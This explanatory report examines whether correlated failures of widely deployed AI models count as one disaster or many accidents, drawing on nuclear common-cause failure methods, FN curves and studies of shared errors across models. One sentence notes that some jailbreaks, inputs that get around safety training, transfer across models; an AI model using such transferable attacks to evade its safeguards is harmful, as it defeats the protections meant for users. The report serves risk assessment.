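# Do correlated AI failures count as one disaster or many accidents?

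## Why does it matter whether harms are counted as one event or many?

Correlated AI failures affect many users for the same reason, usually because they all run the same model, or models built from similar data or software. A plane crash kills its victims together and is clearly one event, but a defect in a widely used AI model can kill people one at a time, in different towns, over many months. It is then unclear whether to count one disaster or many accidents. The choice makes no difference to the results of some risk assessment methods, but it changes the results of others by a factor of a thousand.

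### One flaw in 1,000 hospitals

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same model to score inpatients by their risk of sudden deterioration, so that nurses know whom to check first. The model gives patients a lower risk score if their pulse is slow. But some common heart drugs slow the pulse, so a patient taking one can develop a dangerous infection without the racing heart that would normally signal it. The model scores that patient as low-risk, and the nurses check someone else first. A doctor usually notices the infection in time, but over a year the wrong scores cause 1,000 deaths, one at each hospital.

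The case is invented, but its scale is realistic. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a US government-funded survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of the hospitals that responded, 1,197 bought their electronic records system from the market-leading vendor, and about 90% of those, or roughly 1,080, used predictive AI. That count excludes the roughly half of surveyed hospitals that did not respond. Across all vendors, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, and the most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare. A single company's product could therefore plausibly reach 1,000 hospitals, though they would not necessarily all run the same model with the same settings.

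Each hospital's installation of the model is a deployment, meaning one installation or use of an AI model by one organisation or person. The model's misreading of a slow pulse is a shared flaw, a defect or vulnerability present in many deployments because they use the same or similar models, data or software. The arrival of an infected patient who takes the heart drug is the trigger, the input or circumstance that turns a shared flaw into harm in one deployment.

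Nuclear engineers use much the same distinction. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015), in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, reviewed the terms used to describe failures in nuclear plants' digital control systems. They write that a fault can lie undetected until specific conditions activate it, and that assessing the fault properly requires considering those conditions. In the hospital case, the flaw entered once, when the developer built the model, but was triggered separately for each of 1,000 patients. Whether the year contained one failure or 1,000 depends partly on whether an investigator counts flaws or triggers.

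### The arithmetic of grouping

The simplest way to measure the harm is to add up the deaths, counting each one the same whatever the size of the event. This is called linear summation, and Britain's railways use it routinely. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, calculates risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, which puts rare derailments and everyday falls in stations on a single scale.

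Analysts can include injuries in the same sum by first converting them into fatality-equivalents, which express injuries as fractions of a death. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, counts one serious injury as 0.1 of a death in its *Common Safety Indicators* (2026). At that rate, if the hospital flaw also seriously injured 2,000 patients, the toll would be 1,200 fatality-equivalents, however the harms were grouped. Grouping also makes no difference in standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the expected number of deaths by a money value per death. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that this method adds no premium for deaths that occur together.

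Many people think a death should count for more when it occurs in a larger event. This view is called disaster aversion, or catastrophe aversion among economists. Whether good reasons support it is disputed. The usual way to express it is to give an event with *n* deaths a weight of *n* to the power *a*. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, found that most proposals took some form of this function, commonly with *a* greater than 1, but they thought that no function of the death toll alone had enough justification.

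If the 1,000 hospital deaths count as separate events, each has a weight of 1 to the power a, which is always 1, so the total is 1,000 for every value of a. But the weight of a single event with 1,000 deaths is 1,000 to the power a, which depends heavily on the choice of a.

| Exponent a | Score as one event | Score as 1,000 events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | about 3,980 | 1,000 | about 4 |
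| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

N deaths score N to the power a if counted as one event and N if counted separately, so the ratio between the scores is N to the power (a − 1). This ratio grows with the death toll. At a = 1.2, it is about 1.6 for ten deaths, 4 for a thousand and 16 for a million. Grouping the deaths into several events gives a score between the two. If the hospitals belonged to 100 chains of ten, counting each chain's deaths as one event would give a score of about 1,580 at a = 1.2.

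An exponent below 1 reverses the order, so that scattered deaths score worse than the same number in one event. Rheinberger and Treich cite an experiment on road safety choices that estimated the exponent at 0.84, which would give the single event a score of only about 330.

The figure of 1.2 comes from nuclear regulation. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an advisory committee proposed in 1980 to apply a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to early deaths from reactor accidents. It also suggested a spending limit of $5 million for each "equivalent" early death averted. If the number of deaths in each accident is raised to the power of 1.2, a measure certain to prevent one accident with 1,000 early deaths would justify spending up to about $19.9 billion, compared with $5 billion for a measure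 certain to prevent 1,000 accidents with one early death each. The numerical guidelines that the NRC released for comment in 1982 had no such coefficient.

The committee counted delayed deaths from cancer one for one, without the extra weight it gave early deaths. The same accident would cause both, but the cancer deaths would come years later. So in this proposal, a common cause was not enough to make a death count for more. The hospital deaths don't fit clearly into either category. Each patient dies soon after the model's error, as in an early death, but the deaths are spread over a year and across a country.

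Larger exponents quickly produce very large values. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for the death of one person in an accident that kills nobody else. At a = 2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts for 7 billion francs, and the whole accident for 7 trillion. Høj thinks it is better to model the indirect consequences of large accidents directly than to hide them in an exponent. For the hospital case, this would mean asking how 1,000 deaths from one flaw would affect the health system, and whether those effects would occur if nobody noticed that the deaths were connected.

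Raising each event's harm to a power also gives odd results for injuries. At a = 1.2, a serious injury that happens alone and counts as 0.1 of a death has a weight of only 0.063, so ten such injuries in ten separate events add up to 0.63 of a death instead of one. Anyone who combines fatality-equivalents with disaster aversion has to decide whether to accept this.

### The same deaths on an FN curve

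Regulators of dangerous industries often use a graph called an FN curve instead of a single score. It shows the expected yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. *Societal Risk Assessment* (Pattenden, 2011) describes the curve as a key input to decisions about which risks are tolerable, and applies it to the storage of military explosives.

Suppose a flaw as deadly as the hospital one turns up once a century. If the 1,000 deaths count as one event, the expected frequency of events with at least N deaths is 0.01 per year for every N from 1 to 1,000, so the curve is flat over that range. If the deaths count as separate events, there are on average ten fatal accidents a year, each killing one person, so the curve stands at 10 for N = 1 and is zero from N = 2 onward. Adding up the height of either curve at every value of N gives ten expected deaths a year.

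A regulator who uses the graph draws a criterion line across it and treats any risk above the line as unacceptable. Both axes are logarithmic, and the steepness of the line corresponds to the exponent a. With a slope of 1, a line drawn through ten single deaths a year also passes through the once-a-century event that kills 1,000, because 10 × 1 equals 0.01 × 1,000. Both risks are then just acceptable. With a slope of 2, a line through the same ten single deaths would allow a 1,000-death event only once in 100,000 years, so the flaw exceeds the limit a thousandfold, although the harm to patients is the same.

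Even a slope of 1 is not perfectly neutral. Høj compares a risk of one possible accident with a risk spread over accidents of many sizes, where both just touch the same line. Their expected deaths differ by a factor of 7.5. The line limits each point on the curve separately, not their sum, so two risks can both pass even if one has many more expected deaths.

### When the classification matters

Calling the hospital case one disaster or 1,000 accidents therefore makes no difference to someone who simply adds up deaths. The classification matters when larger events are given extra weight, or when a legal rule sets a threshold or test for each event. For example, if any event with 50 or more deaths had to be reported, the hospital flaw would have twenty times the deaths needed if counted as one event, but none of the 1,000 separate accidents would reach the threshold.

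A rule of this kind can also make a large event count for less. The Office of Rail and Road adds fatality-equivalents linearly, year by year, and compares a five-year weighted average with a reference value. If the average is more than 20% above that value, the regulator looks at the single worst accident of the five years. If that accident was worse than any in the data behind the reference value, the regulator leaves it out and recalculates the average. Under such a procedure, 1,000 deaths could be excluded from the test if they happened in one accident, but nearly all of them would count if they happened in separate accidents. The way deaths are grouped can therefore decide whether the railway passes, even though the sum is linear.

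### Three counting rules

All of this assumes that someone has already decided what an event is. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe as a "bunching of fatalities" and deliberately leave open whether the deaths share a cause, a time, a place or a group of victims. An economist can compare abstract distributions of deaths without settling this, but an official with 1,000 death certificates needs a counting rule, which is a rule for deciding which harms belong to one event. Three such rules are in common use.

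One way to count harms is by time and place, so that harms that happen together are one event. The International Union of Railways (UIC) defines a significant accident as one that involves at least one rail vehicle in motion and causes a death, a serious injury, significant damage or extensive disruption. It includes victims who die up to 30 days later, but their injuries must come from the same accident. By this rule the hospital case is many events, because the patients fell ill in 1,000 buildings on different days.

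One rule counts harms as one event if they have the same cause, which makes the hospital case one event. Lee and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in a *JAMA Health Forum* study of US recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, regardless of how many hospitals had installed the device. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the study found 182 recall events among 60 of the 950 devices studied.

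That answer depends on where the search for a cause stops. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation. Suppose each of the 1,000 hospitals had a monitoring team that missed the problem with slow pulses. There would be 1,000 local failures as well as one flaw in the model, and an investigator who blamed the teams could use the rule to count 1,000 events.

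The **total over a period** rule adds up all the harm within a set period, the observation window, regardless of which deaths belong together. The Office of Rail and Road's annual figures work this way. If the window is a year and the total covers every hospital, the hospital case is one entry of 1,000 deaths. Monthly totals would give twelve entries of about 83 deaths each. A hospital that kept only its own annual total would record one death.

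An annual total also includes deaths unrelated to the flaw. If other faulty devices killed 500 patients in the same year, the total would be 1,500. Grouping deaths by cause would still count the hospital deaths together, but it would leave out the unrelated ones.

| Counting rule | Answer in the hospital case | Score at a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Many: 1,000 events | 1,000 |
| Cause, traced to the model | One event | about 3,980 |
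| Total over a year, all hospitals | One entry | about 3,980 |
| Total over each month, all hospitals | Twelve entries | about 2,420 |

Assessors hardly ever face this choice with a plane crash, because the deaths share a cause, a time and a place. In the hospital case, the harms share a cause but occur at different times and places, so an assessor who gives large events extra weight has to choose a counting rule before calculating anything.

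## When does common-cause failure analysis treat separate failures as one event?

Nuclear engineers count failures as one common-cause event when two or more components fail close together in time from a shared cause. They needed this rule because a reactor's safety depends on spare equipment. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators and can manage with one. If each generator fails to start once in every 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if the same mechanic fits the same wrong part to all three, that mistake can disable them all, and the chance of losing all three is far higher than one in a million.

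### Four criteria

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of these failures that goes back to 1980. The coding manual for it is the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), which engineers often cite by its report number, NUREG/CR-6268. Under the manual, several failures make up one common-cause event if they meet four criteria:

1. At least two components have failed, are degraded, or have a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had called on them.
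2. The failures fall close enough together to put the equipment's safety task in doubt.
3. The failures have a single shared cause, and something links the components to it.
4. The failures lie inside the boundary that analysts have drawn around each component.

The boundary rule excludes many failures that seem to be obvious common-cause failures. If a power cut stops three pumps, the pumps are sound, and analysts build the dependence on electricity directly into their model of the plant. They do the same when one failure leads to another, as when a valve stays shut and the pump behind it runs dry and is wrecked. The common-cause category covers the remaining shared causes, which analysts either can't predict or find too laborious to model one by one.

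In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to digital controls. When redundant copies of a program fail from the same fault, that is an ordinary common-cause failure in their analysis. But they want analysts to model the link explicitly when one digital system's failure causes several others to fail.

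The hospital case could involve many components or only one, though patients would get the same wrong scores either way. If 1,000 hospitals each run their own copy of the model, there are 1,000 components that may share a fault. If they all send patient data to one model on the vendor's servers, there is arguably only one component, and 1,000 hospitals depend on it.

### Causes and coupling factors

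Common-cause failure analysis treats separate failures as one event only when they have a shared cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause.

The NRC explains causes with the example of a pump that fails because of humidity. Humidity is the proximate cause, the condition that an investigator can readily identify. Maintenance staff had failed to seal the pump's control cabinet, which left the pump vulnerable. The NRC calls this a conditioning event. Later, a steam leak filled the room with damp air, which the NRC calls a trigger event. These two events correspond to the shared flaw and the trigger in the hospital case.

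One steam leak can reach several pumps, whereas each patient triggers the flaw in only one hospital. The hospital failures can still count as one event because the NRC requires only that the conditions for either the trigger or the conditioning event affect several components at about the same time, and the flawed model was in all 1,000 hospitals at once.

The five classes of coupling factors are hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. In one of the manual's examples, two diesel generators failed because pins in both had become brittle during manufacture. In another, two cooling pumps overheated eleven days apart because each was misaligned with its motor, and the manual attributes the link to the maintenance staff. Deployments of an AI model can be linked in similar ways. Identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are like a shared design. An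 automatic update is like shared maintenance, and a standard set of instructions for nurses is like a shared operating procedure.

A safety measure can act on the cause or on the coupling, and the effects differ. Removing a cause makes each component fail less often, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share of failures that are common-cause. If the developer halves the number of patients the model misreads, fewer patients die, but every copy still makes the same mistakes. If half of the hospitals switch to a model from an unrelated developer, the number of deaths may stay the same, but a single flaw is less likely to reach every hospital.

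Common-cause analysis is often weakest at identifying the cause. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, criticise the NRC's database because it allows only one cause for each event, usually the proximate one. They found mismatches between the cause codes for whole events and those for the individual failures within them. Analysts had attributed one event to a manufacturing error, but the record for one of its three failures listed age or wear as the cause. Anyone who read only that record would have had no reason to connect the failure to the other two. The hospital deaths would be even harder to connect, because a death certificate would probably name the infection and not mention the model.

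### Belonging by degrees

Plant reports often lack the detail to settle whether two failures had the same cause, so NRC analysts enter a shared-cause factor of 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1 to show how sure they are that the cause was shared. Three steam valves with similar internal damage from one design fault get 1.0. Two valves that stuck, one apparently from wear and the other from misalignment, get 0.5 because poor repair instructions may have caused both problems. Two pumps with water leaks, one from a loose fitting and the other from a missing ring, get 0.1 because it is largely a guess that poor training explains both.

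By analogy, deaths from the same misreading in the same version of a hospital model would get 1.0. If another vendor's model also failed on patients with a slow pulse, and nobody knew whether the two vendors had used similar training data, an analyst might enter 0.5 or 0.1.

Analysts also enter a timing factor, and the manual has separate rules for announced and latent failures. Staff notice an announced failure as soon as it happens, for example when a running pump fails and sets off an alarm. The rule for these failures uses the mission time, which is how long the equipment has to work in an accident, usually 24 hours. A latent failure stays hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. The rule for latent failures uses challenges, which are mostly tests and real demands.

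| Timing factor | Announced failures: time between them | Latent failures: successful challenges to the second component in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Up to one mission time | None |
| 0.5 | One to two mission times | One |
| 0.1 | Two to three mission times | Two |
| Not common-cause | More than three mission times | More than two |

Announced failures also count as separate if staff overhauled the second component in between, in a way that would have cleared the fault.

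The values for latent failures have a rough statistical basis. If the second component works once and then fails, it has failed in one of two attempts, which gives 0.5. Two successes and a failure would give one third, but the NRC thought this was too high and chose 0.1. Plant reports seldom record how many times the second component worked before it failed, so the NRC did not use this statistical model when it coded its database. Where the history is incomplete, analysts can work from the usual test schedule. For example, emergency generators are tested monthly, so the NRC allows for late tests and recommends grouping generator failures up to 39 days apart.

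Analysts multiply the two factors to get the strength of the coupling. In 1990, two feedwater pumps at the San Onofre plant in California leaked 70 days apart. The timing factor was 0.1. The shared-cause factor was 0.5, because more frequent maintenance might have prevented both leaks, so the product was 0.05. If two pumps with this coupling strength had failed outright, analysts would have counted them as 0.05 of a double failure and 1.9 single failures, which still adds up to two failed pumps.

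In 1988, staff at the South Texas plant found damage in two pumps 74 days apart. Both pumps had shaft sleeves made of steel so hard that it was prone to cracking. The analysts still set the timing factor at 1.0, because they reasoned that the degraded condition had existed in all the pumps at the same time. This case is closer to an AI model than the San Onofre leaks are, because the tendency to misread a slow pulse is in every copy of the model from the first day, while leaks develop in each pump at their own pace.

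An assessor who gives large events extra weight could borrow these factors. If the 1,000 hospital deaths had a coupling strength of 0.5, the same arithmetic would count them as half of one 1,000-death event plus 500 single deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, the score would be about 2,490, compared with 1,000 for separate events and about 3,980 for one event. This would be a new use, since the NRC applies the factors to failed components, not deaths, and its analysts can enter groups of at most 16.

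### From counts to probabilities

Analysts code failures this way to estimate how likely a shared cause is to disable the spare equipment along with the rest. The simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that each of these disables the whole group.

The NRC prefers the alpha-factor model, which distinguishes between failures of two components, three components and so on. In a group of *m* components, alpha-k is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly *k* of them:

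α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events with *k* failures. It need not be a whole number, because an event with weak coupling counts as less than one.

The NRC manual has sample figures for diesel generators in groups of three. They comprise about 808.5 single failures, 17.3 double failures and 14.7 triple failures, or 840.5 events in all. Alpha-3 is therefore 14.7 divided by 840.5, or about 0.0174. Double and triple failures together make up about 0.038 of the total, which can serve as beta. For three generators that each fail once in 100 attempts, and that the plant tests at different times, the probability that all three fail is as follows:

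| Assumption | Calculation | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Alpha-factor model | 0.0174 × 0.01 | about 0.00017 |
| Beta-factor model | 0.038 × 0.01 | about 0.00038 |

Shared causes make the loss of all three generators about 170 times as likely as if they failed independently. The beta-factor model gives a probability more than twice as high, because it counts every double failure as a failure of all three.

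These formulas do not include the amount of harm. Three generators that fail together in a routine test count as one event, just as they would if their failure led to a meltdown.

### The same defect at several reactors

The hard steel at South Texas was in the pumps of both of the plant's reactors, so the NRC entered two events, one for each reactor. Under the manual's general rule, analysts who find the same defective design at several reactors enter an event for each unit affected, because one reactor typically doesn't rely on another's equipment. Emergency generators are a partial exception, since neighbouring reactors sometimes share them, but the analysts still make a separate entry for each unit and mark that the event affected more than one.

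One design error in 50 single-reactor plants would therefore count as 50 events. This is a serious obstacle to using the rule for AI, where much of the worry about a shared flaw is that it can reach many places. The NRC's analysts want to know whether a plant's spare equipment failed along with the equipment it was meant to replace, not how much harm one cause did across the country.

The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, all still coded by unit. It found ten cases in which similar equipment failed in two units at the same site close together in time. Six involved strainers, the filters that keep debris out of cooling water. The NRC concluded that coupling is usually weaker between units than within one. Until it has better estimates, analysts are to multiply the alpha factors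 for joint failures across units by 0.1. For four generators at a two-reactor site, this lowers the probability that all four fail from 46 to 4.6 in a million.

The review could not identify cases in which the same cause made one component fail at each of two units. The hospital deaths fit this pattern, with one failure in each place, so the low count of ten is poor evidence that such cases are rare.

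The 2025 paper also bases the grouping of components more on whether they back each other up. An older NRC guide, NUREG/CR-5485, defines a common-cause component group as a set of usually similar components with a high potential to fail from the same cause or causes. At one plant in the paper, the existing risk model grouped three generators from the same manufacturer that were spread over two reactors. The NRC recommends dropping this group because each generator can supply only its own reactor. However, the NRC does group generators from different manufacturers when they back each other up at the same reactor and it uses the same reliability data for both.

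In July 2026, Ma and colleagues still described the database as organised by unit, and a fuller study of failures across units as planned.

The NRC accounts for a shared flaw before it has caused several failures. When it rates how serious an inspection finding is, it adjusts the common-cause probability for any deficiency that could have affected all the redundant components in a system. A developer could do the same for a flaw that has harmed only one patient so far. But the adjustment covers only the affected system, so it would not account for other hospitals with the same flaw.

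### AI systems that check, replace or ignore each other

How this method would count AI failures depends on whether the systems back one another up. Suppose each hospital has a second AI model that checks the first model's scores against the patient's chart, and both models misread a slow pulse. This is redundancy in the nuclear sense, because the second model is meant to catch the first one's mistakes. Both models fail on the same patient within seconds and for the same reason, so both factors are 1.0. But each event covers only one patient, so a thousand such deaths would be 1,000 common-cause events, each with two failed models.

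The beta-factor model shows how much a shared flaw raises the chance that two models fail together. If each model misses one patient in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same patient in one case out of 10,000. If half of each model's misses come from shared flaws, that rises to about one in 200. Finding the true fraction requires measuring how often models err together.

This holds only if the reviewing model reads the chart itself. If it relies on the first model's summary, and that summary leaves out the heart drug, the first model's failure has led to the reviewer's. A nuclear analyst would model that link directly, and replacing the reviewer with a different model might not help.

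AI systems can also serve as each other's backup. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals form 100 networks of ten, and when one hospital's model is out of service, the other nine take over its scoring. The hospitals are then like reactors that can share generators. If the failures meet the timing rule, the flaw produces 100 common-cause events of ten failures each. At an exponent of 1.2, the deaths would score about 1,580, the same as for the 100 hospital chains considered earlier.

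In the hospital case, nobody would have switched to the backup, because nobody knew the scores were wrong. The event would still qualify, since the NRC's criteria cover defects that would have caused a failure if the plant had needed the component. But the discount of 0.1 for failures across units would be hard to justify. It comes from equipment such as pumps and strainers, which wear and clog separately at each reactor, while identical copies of a model have the same flaw everywhere.

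In the original hospital case, no hospital relies on another's model. Each hospital has only one failed component, but a common-cause event requires at least two. An analyst who followed the manual would therefore record 1,000 independent failures and no common-cause event, even with proof that one flaw caused every death.

| Relation between the AI systems | What the shared flaw defeats | Entry for 1,000 deaths |
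|---|---|---|
| A second model checks each score | The check on each patient | 1,000 common-cause events, each with two failures |
| Ten hospitals back each other up | The backup in each network | 100 common-cause events, each with ten failures, if the timing rule allows |
| No hospital relies on another's model | No redundancy between hospitals | 1,000 independent failures |

One objection to the verdict on unrelated users is that hospitals may still share other resources. Suppose the vendor discovers the flaw and withdraws the model everywhere on the same day. One hospital could hire agency nurses to check its patients by hand, but 1,000 hospitals could not all do so in the same week. The agencies are a backup for every hospital, and the withdrawal would overwhelm them, so an analyst who defined the system to include all the hospitals and agencies could count the withdrawal as one event.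 The argument doesn't apply to the deaths before the withdrawal, which put no strain on the agencies because nobody was looking for extra nurses yet.

### What counts as a challenge to an AI model?

Even for AI systems that back each other up, the timing rule can separate failures caused by the same flaw. Suppose an update crashes the model, which is an announced failure. If the vendor sends the update to all ten hospitals in a network overnight, the crashes fall within 24 hours of each other and the timing factor is 1.0. If the vendor sends it to one hospital every four days, each crash comes more than three mission times after the last, so they count as ten separate failures under the rule. The 24-hour mission time comes from reactor accidents, and there is no particular reason to use it for a hospital model.

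The number of events also depends on how often the flaw is triggered. For events with more than two failures, analysts use the highest timing factor between any two consecutive failures. If analysts ignored the limit to one unit and treated the hospital deaths as announced failures, 1,000 deaths spaced evenly over a year would be less than nine hours apart. The timing factor would be 1.0, and the rule would link all the deaths into one event. If the trigger were rarer and the flaw killed 100 patients a year, the deaths would be more than three and a half days apart. The rule would then link none of them and count 100 separate events, even though the flaw was just as widely shared.

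The hospital flaw is latent, so the timing factor depends on the number of successful challenges between failures. If two hospitals in the same network have deaths three weeks apart, the second hospital's model might score 4,000 patients correctly in between. If every correct score counts as a successful challenge, there have been far more than two, and the deaths are separate events. If only an infected patient on the heart drug counts as a challenge, there may have been no successful challenges before the second hospital's patient who died, and the timing factor is 1.0.

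The NRC defines a challenge as an opportunity to detect the failure mechanism with high probability. This supports the narrower reading, because a patient with a normal pulse gives no opportunity to detect the flaw. The distinction hardly matters for many pump faults, because if a pump can't start, any attempt to start it will reveal the fault. But an AI model can answer thousands of ordinary queries correctly and still have the flaw.

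The definition also helps decide which tests count as successful challenges. Suppose one patient in 500 is both infected and on the drug. A monthly audit of 100 randomly chosen patients would have an 18% chance of including such a patient, so a pass would not count. An audit of 1,500 patients would have a 95% chance. A test made up entirely of patients on the drug could reach the same chance with far fewer patients.

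Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In the hospital case, a doctor usually notices the infection despite the low score. If 20 patients get a wrong score for every one who dies, someone who looks only at deaths could count up to 19 survivors as successes before the next death and conclude that the deaths are unrelated. But the timing rule concerns failures of the component, and the model failed all 20 times, so each wrong score should count as a failure whether or not the patient survived.

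Intermittent flaws are harder to handle. Many AI models can give different answers to the same input at different times. If a flaw misleads the model in only one out of every ten cases that could trigger it, the probability that the second hospital's copy gets at least three such cases right before it fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The rule would then usually treat the two failures as separate, even though both copies have the same flaw. Three successes in a second pump are some evidence that the first pump's problem has not reached it, but three successes in a copy of the same model may show only that the flaw is intermittent.

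The South Texas pump analysis avoided this difficulty by basing the timing factor on when the defect was present, not on when staff found the damage. Hospitals could do the same if they recorded which version of the model each was running, and when.

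## How strongly are the failures of AI deployments correlated?

Copies of one AI model make nearly the same mistakes on the same inputs, and models from different companies share far more mistakes than they would by chance. Most of this evidence comes from test questions, and it is much weaker evidence about whether harms in different places occur together.

Failures can be correlated because deployments run the same model, because their models were built from the same base model, or because separate developers used similar data and methods. A hospital can escape a flaw in one vendor's model by switching vendors, but the new model may have the same flaw if the two vendors share a base model or training data.

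### What an error correlation means

Researchers usually put the same questions to every model and record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two models' records is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how the correlation ρ and the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, determine how often both models are wrong:

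P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families. If the two hospital models described earlier, which each miss one patient in 100, had that correlation, both would miss the same patient about once in 370 cases. That is about 27 times as often as if their errors were independent, when it would happen once in 10,000 cases.

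### Identical models

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they apply the same learned patterns to any input. If the software has no random element, identical inputs give identical outputs, and the correlation between the copies' failures is 1.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found perfectly correlated scores in real deployments. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants by how they play online games. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, which linked 142 pairs of employers. Anyone who applied to both employers in a pair, for positions that used the shared model, would get the same score from both. But very few applicants applied to two such positions, so the perfect correlation had little effect.

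Chatbots and similar systems often choose their words partly at random, but this does little to make their errors independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities from rough reasoning. A typical model's repeated answers had a correlation of 0.92 in one analysis, so 30 answers held about as much information as 1.08 independent ones.

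*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for computer code. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers simulated majority votes among the programs. Votes among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the five programs came from at least two models.

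Local settings can make failures less correlated across copies of the same AI system. If one hospital alerts nurses at a lower risk score than another, the same wrong score may trigger an alert at the first hospital but not at the second.

### Models built on the same base

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on data for their own task. Suppose three vendors fine-tune the same base model to score hospital patients. If the base model treats a slow pulse as a sign of low risk, and the vendors' data include few infected patients on heart drugs that slow the pulse, all three products may keep the flaw.

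According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), shared components may make deployed systems fail together. The paper notes that some jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training, work on several models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random choices. Pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjustment for accuracy, company and other features.

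In another set of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found two Meta models that gave the same wrong answer in 97% of cases where both were wrong. One appears to be a version of the other that can also process images. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed in 99.87% of such cases, although neither company has publicly described a link between them. A hospital that buys a second model as a check could therefore get a near copy of the first without knowing it.

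In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin of the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler tested whether a base model's weaknesses carry over to different tasks. They fine-tuned eight image models on four sets of pictures and eight language models on four sets of text. Base models that did badly on one image task tended to do badly on the others. The pattern was weaker for text, where sorting news articles and judging sentiment had less in common.

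This is weak evidence. Each correlation uses only eight base models, the image tests used 500 pictures each, and the models included ResNet50 and Llama 2, both long out of date. Li and colleagues also correlated average error rates rather than errors on the same inputs. If some base models are better at everything, their error rates will correlate across tasks even if no two products fail for the same reason.

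A shared developer seems to add less to the correlation than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But same-family pairs accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and cross-family pairs 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Joint errors also depend on each model's accuracy, so a less closely related model is not a better check if it makes more mistakes.

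### Independently built models

Systems from separate developers can have correlated failures even if they share no components. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model, which starts from the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Suppose that 5% of patients are hard to assess, and that two unrelated models each miss 20% of them and none of the others. Each model then misses 1% of all patients. If the models err independently on the hard patients, both miss 4% of them, or one patient in 500 overall. That is 20 times the rate if errors were independent across all patients, and the increase comes entirely from differences between patients. Similar training data can strengthen the effect. If both developers used records with few patients on heart drugs, both models would perform poorly on the same patients.

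Li and colleagues ran small tests of how using similar methods and data affects the correlation between models' errors. When different algorithms learned to predict Californian house prices from the same data, the errors of every pair were positively correlated, and among three of the algorithms the correlations were above 0.7. On small photographs, some of the less similar algorithms had only weakly correlated errors. The researchers also trained eight versions of one algorithm, leaving a different variable out of each. The versions' errors were most alike when the missing variables mattered little. By the same logic, two hospital models that both rely heavily on pulse could share a flaw even if their other inputs differ. The researchers didn't tune their models for accuracy, so the exact correlations are a poor guide to commercial products.

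In the classic experiment on independent development, reported in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 human programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the 27 versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

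Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a first round of 200 tests. Of a million further inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

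The researchers traced most of the faulty programs to one geometric mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation alone, because the researchers found the mistake in the code.

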